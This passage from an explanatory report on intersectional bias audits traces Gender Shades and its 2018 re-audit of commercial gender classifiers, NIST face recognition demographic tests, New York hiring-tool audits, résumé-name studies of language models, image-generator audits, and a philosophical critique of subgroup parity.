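Researchers who find a security flaw in a program usually warn its maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Buolamwini and Gebru released their results in much the same way:

1. They tested the three products in April and May 2017.
2. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed.
3. On February 9, 2018, *The New York Times* reported the results, and the published paper named the companies.
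4. On February 24, Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference on fairness and pointed the audience to IBM's results for its new version.

IBM responded 66 days after the December notice, which puts its release on February 23, the day before Buolamwini's presentation. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several competitors at once, because a company that fixes its product puts pressure on the others. Some earlier audits had kept the vendors anonymous or tested only one. The one-day gap between Microsoft's and Face++'s updates is probably a coincidence rather than one company reacting to the other, since retraining a commercial classifier takes longer than a day.

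In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, said that IBM's new model had a more balanced set of half a million images and a different neural network. Microsoft announced in June that it had expanded and revised its training and test images, started collecting more images with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier. It said these changes had cut error rates for darker-skinned people "by up to 20 times". Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three, but Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language blog posts and American media, so they would have missed anything it said in China.

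### The same portraits fifteen months later

In the re-audit on August 21, 2018, Raji and Buolamwini added two products that Gender Shades had not tested. One was Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police. The other came from Kairos, a small company that had publicly welcomed the first audit.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM | Amazon | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2017 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% | not tested | not tested |
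| Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2018 | 1.52% | about 4.1% | 16.97% | 31.37% | 22.50% |
| Error gap, 2017 (points) | 20.8 | 33.7 | 34.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Error gap, 2018 (points) | 1.52 | 3.6 | 16.71 | 31.37 | 22.50 |
| Error rate, everyone, 2018 | about 0.5% | about 1.6% | about 4.4% | 8.66% | 6.60% |

Raji and Buolamwini describe the improvement for darker-skinned women as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error". These figures are percentage points, which makes IBM's and Microsoft's improvements look more similar than they were. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points and Microsoft's by 19.3, but IBM eliminated only about half of its errors on these women, while Microsoft eliminated 93%. IBM's new version still mislabelled 46 of the 271 women.

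Accuracy for lighter-skinned men barely improved, since none of the old versions had made more than about three errors on them. The overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, and these companies improved accuracy for darker-skinned women without reducing it for any other group.

The re-audit used the same portraits as the first audit, and Microsoft's new version labelled nearly all the darker-skinned women correctly. Poor lighting may have contributed to the old versions' errors, but it did not make the faces impossible to classify.

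As in 2017, the error rates leave out portraits in which a program found no face. Microsoft's 1.52% fits four errors among 263 or 264 darker-skinned women, but no whole number of errors among all 271, so seven or eight of them probably received no label. Counting those as failures raises Microsoft's rate to a little over 4%, still a large improvement on 2017.

Amazon's product mislabelled the gender of 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Its error rate on darker-skinned women was almost as high as that of the two worst products the year before.

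### Whether naming the companies caused the change

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit pushed the companies it named to fix their products. They point out that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and that in August 2018 the two companies Gender Shades had not named were well behind those it had.

The comparison between named and unnamed companies is weak evidence. Nobody had run PPB through Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017, so either company may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this. All three named companies received both the private notice and the publicity, so the comparison also can't show which of the two mattered.

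Another difficulty is that the companies heard about the results seven months after the tests, and some of the improvement may date from those months. Some of IBM's probably does, since Puri said in February 2018 that his team had been working on the new model for eight to nine months, which means it started around May or June 2017. He said the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though IBM had taken up the questions Buolamwini raised and tried her benchmark.

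Microsoft is a better example of an audit's influence. In its announcement six months after the notice, the company responded to the concerns about darker-skinned women and directed readers to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had also collected data specifically on skin tone, which they would have had less reason to do if they had looked only at overall accuracy.

The Kairos case shows that concern without outside testing may not be enough. The company's founder wrote publicly that the issue resonated with him as a minority founder in the industry, but six months after Gender Shades came out, the company's product still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Kairos is only one company, however, and it released an update two months later.

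A company can also improve its score by tuning its product to the test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given PPB to any company, but the 2018 paper explains how to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM did so. IBM's remaining 17% error rate suggests that it did not tune its product to those portraits, or tuned it poorly. The much lower rates for Microsoft and Face++ may reflect a real improvement for darker-skinned women generally, or one mainly for politicians who face the camera in steady light.

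Raji and Buolamwini recommended testing the products on a separate collection with a similar balance of people. They later warned that a narrow audit can lead companies to focus on the groups and the task it covers. A company that fixes gender classification may still offer age estimation or face recognition that works poorly for the same women.

### Two error rates for the same IBM product

IBM reported that the new version of its program mislabelled 3.46% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 16.97%. IBM had used its own copy of the benchmark, but the figures differed mainly because IBM counted only labels given with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every label.

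An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 200 of the 271 women score above 99% and that the program mislabels seven of them, an error rate of 3.5%. That calculation leaves out the other 71 women, 39 of whom the program also mislabels.

A confidence cutoff is reasonable if the customer discards low-confidence answers or passes them to a person. But the error rate above the cutoff must be reported with the share of each group that scores above it. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned people. If the new version's scores had a similar pattern, a 99% cutoff would have left a far larger share of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned people without an answer.

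Other IBM researchers, Muthukumar and colleagues, got a figure close to the auditors'. The product they tested in August 2018 mislabelled 17.5% of the darker-skinned women in their own collection of portraits from the same parliaments.

The choice of cutoff probably also explains why eWeek's *IBM Addresses AI Bias with Massive Image Archive* claims a "nearly 10-fold decrease" in IBM's error rate. The 34.7% from Gender Shades is almost exactly ten times IBM's 3.46%, but the Gender Shades figure covers every woman who got a label, while IBM's covers only the women the program was most confident about. The error rate fell by half when calculated the same way both times.

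### Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini published the re-audit in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), replied within a day or so. He called the paper and the press coverage "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition has one feature that describes a face, including its apparent gender, and another for face recognition. Wood said that the two use different technology and training data, so the error rate on one can't measure the accuracy of the other. He also said that customers mostly use the face-description feature to search photo collections.

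The objection is correct, and the researchers had invited it by writing that they wanted to "expose performance vulnerabilities in commercial facial recognition products". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took Amazon's side in its *Note to Press*. It added that police do not use software to determine the gender of people they meet, and that reporters therefore had no basis for linking the study to law enforcement.

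Buolamwini (2019) replied to Wood at length in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, she pointed out that police can use gender to narrow a search for a suspect. She also argued that any product that analyzes faces needs testing for bias. Inquirer's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* quotes her as doubting that a company with one biased face product could have others entirely free of bias.

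The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 face recognition programs and found large racial differences in false matches, so her suspicion was right for the industry in general. Amazon's system was harder to check. Wood wrote that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside AWS, though he offered to help NIST find a way to test it.

Wood also objected that the researchers hadn't said what confidence threshold they used. Amazon recommended 99% for police work. ITIF agreed that ignoring confidence had exaggerated the problem, and cited IBM's two error rates as proof. But ITIF compared IBM's 3.46% with "16.97 percent reported in the initial study", when the initial study had reported 34.7% and the 16.97% came from the re-audit of the new version. ITIF also didn't mention that both figures were for darker-skinned women alone.

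Buolamwini answered that a program can report high confidence and still be wrong, and that customers often keep the default settings. At least one police customer ignored Amazon's recommendation. A spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used Rekognition only to generate leads and that officers made the decisions. An analyst in neighboring Clackamas County had complained in correspondence that Amazon's documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

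The sheriff's office was matching faces, so its practice is not evidence about the error rate in gender classification, but it does show that customers may not use the setting a vendor recommends. An auditor who wants to know what customers will experience therefore has good reason to report results at the default setting, and ideally at the recommended one too.

Amazon also objected that the test was out of date, because the company had updated Rekognition in November 2018. ITIF made the same point about Kairos, which had released its update in October. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version, since older versions can stay in use.

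Amazon said it had tested the new version on more than 12,000 pictures, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. A test of that size can detect small gaps. If a program mislabels about 5% of each of two groups of 1,000 people, chance alone will rarely separate their error rates by more than two points. So either Amazon had fixed a 31-point gap within three months or its pictures were much easier to classify than PPB's.

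Wood's post doesn't give the error rates or say where the pictures came from. It also sorts people by ethnicity, the kind of label Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided, instead of by skin type. Buolamwini objected to the lack of detail about the people in the pictures.

In a second test, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99% threshold. A buyer also needs to know how many true matches the system misses, because a higher threshold prevents false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. Wood did not report how many Rekognition missed, or for whom.

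### A million faces from Flickr

IBM responded to the audit with new data as well as a new product. In June 2018 it announced two collections of face images to help other developers. One would have about a million faces, compared with 200,000 in the largest existing collection with labelled attributes. According to eWeek, IBM planned to use location tags on Flickr pictures to balance the mix of countries. The other would have 36,000 faces for testing, with equal numbers by ethnicity, gender and age.

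IBM released Diversity in Faces, the larger of the two collections, in early 2019. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini had informed it. The collection was released too late to explain the improvement that Raji and Buolamwini measured in August 2018.

The pictures carried Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a photograph. The photographer grants the licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it. Even people who uploaded pictures of themselves had agreed to the reuse of a photograph, not to having their faces measured for face recognition research. Raji and Buolamwini later cited Diversity in Faces as an example of how a company can violate people's consent while trying to make its data more varied.

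Collecting faces without consent is an especially awkward problem for intersectional evaluation. If a collection has too few darker-skinned women, the obvious remedy is to find more, and the cheapest way is to take pictures from the web without asking. The faces collected most eagerly are then those of the people the software serves worst, and they may be used to improve products that police will use on those same people. Sony avoided this for FHIBE by paying volunteers who had given consent, but that costs far more.

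### Withdrawals in 2020

The audit soon became part of a campaign against police use of face recognition. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to three federal agencies, including the FBI. San Francisco, Oakland, and Somerville, Massachusetts, were among the first cities to restrict or ban the technology.

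Microsoft supported regulation but opposed a complete ban. In early 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said that barring all government use "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect". He said a ban would end uses such as the search for missing children in New Delhi. Local reports and Delhi's High Court had questioned how well that project worked.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, three of the five audited companies stopped selling face recognition to police, at least temporarily. IBM left the market and shut down its service. Microsoft promised not to sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. Amazon said it would pause police use for at least a year.

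Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces IBM's decision partly to Gender Shades. That seems fair, since the audit had made the problem widely known, and it helps explain why face recognition was among the things the companies gave up. But the largest protests about policing in decades explain the timing much better, since all three companies acted within days of each other during those protests, two years after the audit.

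Microsoft went further and dropped gender classification altogether. The Algorithmic Justice League quotes Microsoft's decision not to support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, and makeup", which was due to be retired in 2023. Microsoft had by then cut its error gap on PPB to 1.52 points, so the gap is unlikely to have been the reason. The word "purports" suggests doubt about whether software can infer such things from a face at all. Scheuerman and colleagues had objected to two-category gender classification on similar grounds, which better accuracy would not have addressed.

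### The products and promises in 2026

Nobody can now repeat the 2018 re-audit in full. IBM no longer makes software that recognizes or analyzes faces, Microsoft has retired its gender classifier, and the Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the portraits.

Amazon still offered Rekognition in November 2024, when it last updated AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms*. Its pause on police use has lasted well beyond the first year, but it is narrower than most headlines suggested. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that the pause applied to police departments using the face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. That wording leaves out Rekognition's other features, and it is unclear whether a federal agency counts as a police department.

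Computer Weekly asked Amazon about its moratorium after the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. A spokesperson said it was "false" to suggest that Amazon had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it, since Rekognition has many features that don't involve faces. That answer would be consistent with an FBI project that searches video for objects, but it leaves unclear whether the moratorium would stop the FBI from comparing faces.

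Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, disputes that the company kept its promise. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported in June 2024 on his UK lawsuit, which alleges that Amazon sold Rekognition's face recognition to British police. Amazon denies letting police use the face comparison feature.

Microsoft's promise depends on Congress, which has moved slowly. Members first proposed a moratorium on federal use of face recognition in 2020 and were still trying to pass one in September 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats had brought back a bill to ban federal agencies from using it. The bill also covers other biometric surveillance. Agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems, according to Kimery's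 *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026).

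## Combined-group tests of face recognition, hiring tools and generative models

IBM and Microsoft no longer sell gender classifiers, but many organizations now use software that recognizes faces, ranks job applicants or produces text and pictures. Researchers have tested all of these on combined groups and often find uneven treatment. The worst-treated group differs between kinds of system and sometimes between two programs that do the same job.

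### Two kinds of error in face recognition

A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. It makes a false match when photos of two different people score above a threshold, and a false non-match when two photos of the same person score below it. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody.

If pairs of people from one group tend to get higher similarity scores, that group will have more false matches and often fewer false non-matches. The largest study of such differences is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST. In the police mugshots they tested, Black people had raised false match rates but the lowest false non-match rates of any racial group, though the second result may be due to less time having passed between their photographs. A single accuracy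 figure would partly hide both differences, so Grother and colleagues want testers to report both rates for every group at the same threshold.

A false match also involves two people, and the tester has to decide which pairs to compare. Programs rarely match a young Polish man to an elderly Nigerian woman, so most random pairs are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a Homeland Security study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairing. A good test therefore has to use combined groups even if it only measures overall accuracy.

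### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots were labeled by race, so the researchers used country of birth instead for the other collections.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the program, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. When programs compared two photographs to verify a person's identity, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

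Some programs from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, although the study did not investigate causes or relate errors to skin tone.

NIST found higher rates of false matches for African American women when programs searched for one face in a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. This is the closest parallel to Gender Shades, and the consequences can be worse, since a false match may lead to a false accusation. Establishing it took a separate test because Gender Shades examined gender classification, which is a different task. Grother and colleagues complained, much as Amazon had, that people were citing studies of gender classification as evidence about face recognition.

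Police often search without a threshold and get a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, as the sheriff's office in Washington County apparently did. The program then always returns candidates, even when the suspect isn't in the database. Differences in false match rates don't matter in these searches. The outcome depends on how well an officer can tell the candidates apart, which the NIST study didn't test.

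### Why small rates matter in large databases

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that NIST tests any program a developer submits, including early versions unlikely to reach customers. This is a fair reason not to treat the worst results as typical. The trade group also stresses that modern face recognition is highly accurate overall.

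Low error rates are less reassuring in a search, because every extra face in the database is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an invented example. A database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The program falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs of women and one in 10 million pairs of men, and it never confuses a woman with a man. For a woman who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

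1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%

A man has about a 0.8% chance of being mistaken for somebody in the database. Women are more than 20 times as likely to be mistaken, though they make up only a fifth of the database.

### The latest results

NIST now tests database searches on eight combined groups, divided by sex and by four regions of birth. According to NIST's explanation of these tests, updated in December 2025, it sets each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database return someone else. It then measures this error rate for the other groups.

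The differences between programs are enormous. In one of NIST's examples, no group has a rate more than three times that of East European women, so at most 0.6% of searches go wrong. In another, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. Part of that difference comes from the database, which contains far more East Asian women than any other group. Dividing each rate by the number of people from the same group in the database gives a rough false match rate for a single comparison:

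| Women born in | Number in the database | Wrong results per search, relative to East European women | False matches per comparison, relative to East European women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | about 19 | about 50 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | about 200 | about 60 |

The examples for West African and East Asian women may come from different programs. Even so, most of the tenfold difference between them reflects how many women from each group are in the database. An agency with a different database could find that West African women fare worst.

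The best face recognition programs show much smaller differences between groups than the rest. In 2019, NIST found that the database search programs with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues could detect no differences in false matches for several of them, including one from the French company Idemia. A buyer therefore doesn't have to give up accuracy to get equal treatment. But NIST still concludes that leading programs generally distribute errors unevenly, with more false matches for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young. It advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which protects everyone from false matches but causes more missed matches for all groups.

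In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) says that a leading program should always find a person who is in the database if the photograph is reasonably clear and recent. He lists demographic differences among the exceptions. One of his examples is a program that returned the wrong person in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database.

### Fifty groups instead of eight

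For programs that compare two photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also groups people by age. Its five regions, five age bands and two sexes make 50 groups. One program in NIST's examples falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times as high.

NIST summarizes the 50 rates in several ways. One divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, which is less affected by a few very high values than an ordinary average. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported in July 2022 that this ratio ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches, but was nearly always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches.

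The same article shows how much results depend on which groups are compared. Corsight AI, a face recognition company, announced that its program had equal false match rates for Black and white men and women. Yet in the NIST test, the program's false match rate for its worst group was 20.6 times the geometric mean. Both results can be true because NIST's test also covers age and people from other parts of the world.

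### New York City's hiring audits

Hiring tools are harder to check than clinical models that predict strokes. Stroke predictions can be compared with what later happens to the patients, but nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Auditors usually compare how often the tool selects people from each group, the same kind of evidence used in Tommie Moore's lawsuit.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires combined-group tests of hiring tools. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules require figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

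The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The invented company hired 16% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and no Black women. Overall, it hired 20% of women and 20% of men, so the impact ratio for sex is 20/20, or 1.00. The ratio for race is also 1.00, but when race and sex are combined, white men have a ratio of 16/30, or 0.53, and Black women have a ratio of zero.

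The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. If only 10 of the company's 1,000 applicants had been Black women, the auditor could have omitted their ratio. This exemption avoids unstable ratios, but it makes the exclusion of a small combined group easier to overlook.

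When a hiring tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors count the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, groups with equal shares above the median may still get interviews at different rates.

The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with poor results. Publishing a low ratio is still risky for an employer, because a ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold may help a plaintiff under federal law.

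Few employers appear to publish audits or the required notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an unflattering audit has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published ratios are probably better than those of a typical tool.

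Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Résumés with swapped names

Researchers can test a hiring tool without knowing who deserves the job. They change only the name on a résumé and see whether the tool's response changes. The names signal race and sex, and since the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference must come from the names. Economists have long used this method on human employers, and researchers can easily repeat it thousands of times with language models.

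In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested résumé screening for bias by race and gender combined. They used three language models that convert text to numbers, and ranked more than 500 résumés by how closely they matched 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. Black men fared worst, and the models never favored them over white men.

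These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they show that the preference was consistent but not how many applicants would lose an interview because of it. Wilson and Caliskan also found that résumé length and name frequency affected the results. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for familiar names, though this would still disadvantage the same applicants.

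Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b) to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cutoff, the differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. This effect is small for one applicant but could add up if many employers used the same model. Reporting results by race alone would understate the penalty on Black men by averaging their scores with the higher scores of Black women.

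A 2024 test by Bloomberg found a different pattern. Its reporters asked GPT-3.5 to rank eight equally qualified résumés, one each for a man and a woman from four racial or ethnic groups, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of several jobs. Without bias, each group would rank first 12.5% of the time. For a software engineering job, GPT-3.5 ranked names associated with Black women first only 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most favored group. That is an impact ratio of 0.64, well below the four-fifths threshold. For jobs in human resources and retail, the model seldom ranked men first.

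The three studies differ on which group fares worst, which isn't surprising given their different models, names and tasks. Gender Shades found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, but an auditor who tested only Black women for that reason would have missed the main finding of two of the three studies. The results are good evidence that this kind of bias can occur, but they can't show how large it is in the tools employers use in late 2026, because developers have since replaced the models tested.

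### A benchmark for language models

Chatbots do many things besides ranking résumés, and each task needs its own measure. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, introduced the ComFair benchmark in October. They took questions about one attribute from existing tests and added further attributes without changing anything else, so that "female employee" might become "older female employee". This produced 479,066 new items, each paired with its original, for four tasks. Two of the tasks, deciding whether a text is biased and choosing the right or less biased option, have correct answers, unlike the other two, continuing a text and replying in a conversation.

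In one item, a college counselor advises a woman who is good at science and a man who wants to give up computer science for film. The question is which of them wants to study a technical subject. One model answered correctly but switched to the man after the researchers described both people as Asian.

For tasks with correct answers, Zhang and colleagues count both the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right. When they added "Black" to texts about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of its previously correct answers wrong and 44% of its previously wrong answers right. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.64. Adding "White" instead lowered the score to 0.35, so averaging the two versions would hide most of the change.

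A high F1 score on this task may, however, reflect a model that calls every text biased. Qwen3-8B, one of the smallest models, had the highest score on the original gender texts, 0.891, and adding a race never changed whether its answers were correct. A model that called every text biased would show the same pattern, and would score about 0.89 if 80% of the texts were biased. When "female" was added to texts about race, Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.023, again with no change in which answers were correct. That can happen only if the two scores cover different mixes of texts, so differences of this size mean little.

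Tasks without a correct answer need a judge. Zhang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, rate each response from 0 (no bias) to 100. These are its average ratings for four of the ten models when they continued texts about gender:

| Model | Original text | "White" added | "Black" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.0 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.5 | 32.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1 | 45.5 | 38.6 |
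| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |

All ten models produced more biased text after the researchers added "White", and the rating was higher than with "Black" in every case. Developers may have trained their models to be especially careful when a text mentions Black people, but the researchers didn't test this.

Because a model used as a judge can itself be biased, the researchers compared GPT-5.2's ratings with people's. The two sets of ratings agreed on whether bias rose or fell in 35 of 40 comparisons, and both showed an increase for all ten models after "White" was added. Ratings from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with GPT-5.2's in 32 of 40 comparisons. The effect of adding "Black" is less certain. For six models whose scores the paper lists, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found less bias in all six after "Black" was added, whereas GPT-5.2 found more bias in four of them.

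Any extra word might change a model's answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adding "standing" to multiple-choice questions given to five models. It lowered the average F1 score by 0.008, while adding "White" raised it by 0.025 and adding "Black" raised it by 0.102. The race of the people in the question therefore had its own effect, at least on that task.

ComFair measures how sensitive a model is to an added attribute, which is narrower than measuring how it treats a combined group. The main results pool gender texts about women and men to measure the effect of adding "Black", so they can't show whether the models treat Black women worse than Black men, the difference that mattered most in the résumé studies.

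### Pictures of "a person"

A picture of a light-skinned man is an acceptable response to the prompt "a person", but if an image generator draws hardly anyone else in hundreds of attempts, its output as a whole is skewed. Auditors therefore measure the share of pictures that show each group instead of an error rate, and compare it with a standard such as equal shares or the make-up of the world's population.

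*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* audited Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in this way in early 2026. It used four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. Software then labelled the people's gender and race and measured their skin:

| Share of 1,600 pictures | Gemini | GPT Image |
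|---|---|---|
| Labelled women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Labelled Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Fitzpatrick types IV to VI | about 15% | about 0.3% |

The racial imbalance is extreme, since most of the world's people live in Asia. Each model also strongly favors one gender, but the average again hides this, with women in 61.5% of the pictures across both models. GPT Image's results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. It drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and women 73% of the time for "someone".

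The labels are doubtful. The software labelled 38 of the people in GPT Image's 1,600 pictures as Black, but it classed only about four of the pictures as skin types IV to VI. It must therefore have measured at least 34 of the people it labelled Black as type I, II or III. Some may really be light-skinned, but more likely the race labels or the skin measurements are often wrong.

The gender labels came from DeepFace, which in an earlier test on generated faces had labelled only a third of Black women and about half of white women as women. It did much better on Gemini's pictures, since it labelled nearly all of them as women. But if it missed some women in GPT Image's pictures, that model's bias toward men is smaller than it appears.

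The audit also reports that both models gave women darker skin than men, and suggests that blush and warm-toned make-up explain this. The averages for each prompt support the pattern for Gemini but not for GPT Image. GPT Image drew mostly women only for the prompt "someone", which also produced its lightest average skin tone. A more direct test would be to count the darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men that each model drew, ideally with people checking the labels.

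## Whether comparing subgroups captures intersectionality

Auditors of gender classifiers, face recognition, hiring tools and image generators all use intersectionality in much the same way, by listing combined groups and comparing the system's results for each. Several philosophers and social scientists object that this reduces a theory of power to a table of groups. In Black feminist thought, racism and sexism are arrangements that institutions maintain, but a table records only each person's group and the program's results for that group. In practice, a company that has equalized its results across groups may believe it has dealt with discrimination.

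### Parity among eight groups

The philosopher Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, calls the usual approach "PA", for parity and attributes. On this view, an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistical measure, such as an approval or error rate, is about equal across all groups defined by combinations of protected attributes.

*(Un)Fairness in AI*, a summary for other philosophers on the Blog of the APA, describes an imaginary company that hires applicants who an algorithm predicts will succeed. Race, gender and disability, with two values each, give eight groups, from white men without a disability to Black women with one. Under PA, the algorithm is fair if every group has the same chance of being hired, say 30%.

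Kong takes her main examples of PA from Kearns and colleagues and from Foulds and colleagues. The description fits Foulds and colleagues better because they limit the ratio between every pair of groups, whereas Kearns and colleagues tolerate larger gaps in smaller groups.

### Categories and the systems behind them

Kong objects that PA concentrates on identity categories and neglects the oppression that makes those categories matter. In her example, Gender Shades, programs may do worst on Black women because the training pictures include few of them. She suggests that the low-paid online workers who collect such pictures may unconsciously treat white men as typical humans, and that teams of mostly white, male developers then fail to notice the result. The workers also have little freedom, since a platform may ban those who don't follow instructions. Nobody in this chain has to intend harm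 for the oppression to be "structural", a term Kong takes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it for injustice that ordinary routines produce.

Kong offers this account only as a possibility. The known facts about the older benchmarks support her general point better than her own example does. The makers of IJB-A didn't need to be biased to end up with a dataset of mostly lighter-skinned men, because they collected pictures of public figures.

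Comparing error rates across subgroups need not be a misuse of intersectionality, though the objection is right that evaluators should also investigate why the rates differ, which a table of rates can't show. Crenshaw asked the Los Angeles police for figures by precinct, and Tommie Moore relied on a count of employees by race and sex. Both wanted the numbers as evidence of what was happening to people. Such comparisons become a problem when evaluators define fairness as equal numbers.

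### Where to stop dividing people

Kong also argues that PA faces a dilemma. If it requires parity among all possible groups, the division continues until every group contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already give 2³⁰ groups, more than a billion. Parity between individuals would also no longer have any particular connection to women of color. If the division stops earlier, somebody has to choose the attributes, and that choice may be as arbitrary as the gerrymandering PA was supposed to prevent.

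In one of her examples, a company's past hiring data favor Asian men who hold work visas and studied on the East Coast over Asian men who are US citizens and studied on the West Coast. The second group may need protection, or the difference may be a coincidence, and no one can tell which from the data alone. Using only legally protected attributes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the law changes. Protection for sexual orientation, for instance, is fairly recent.

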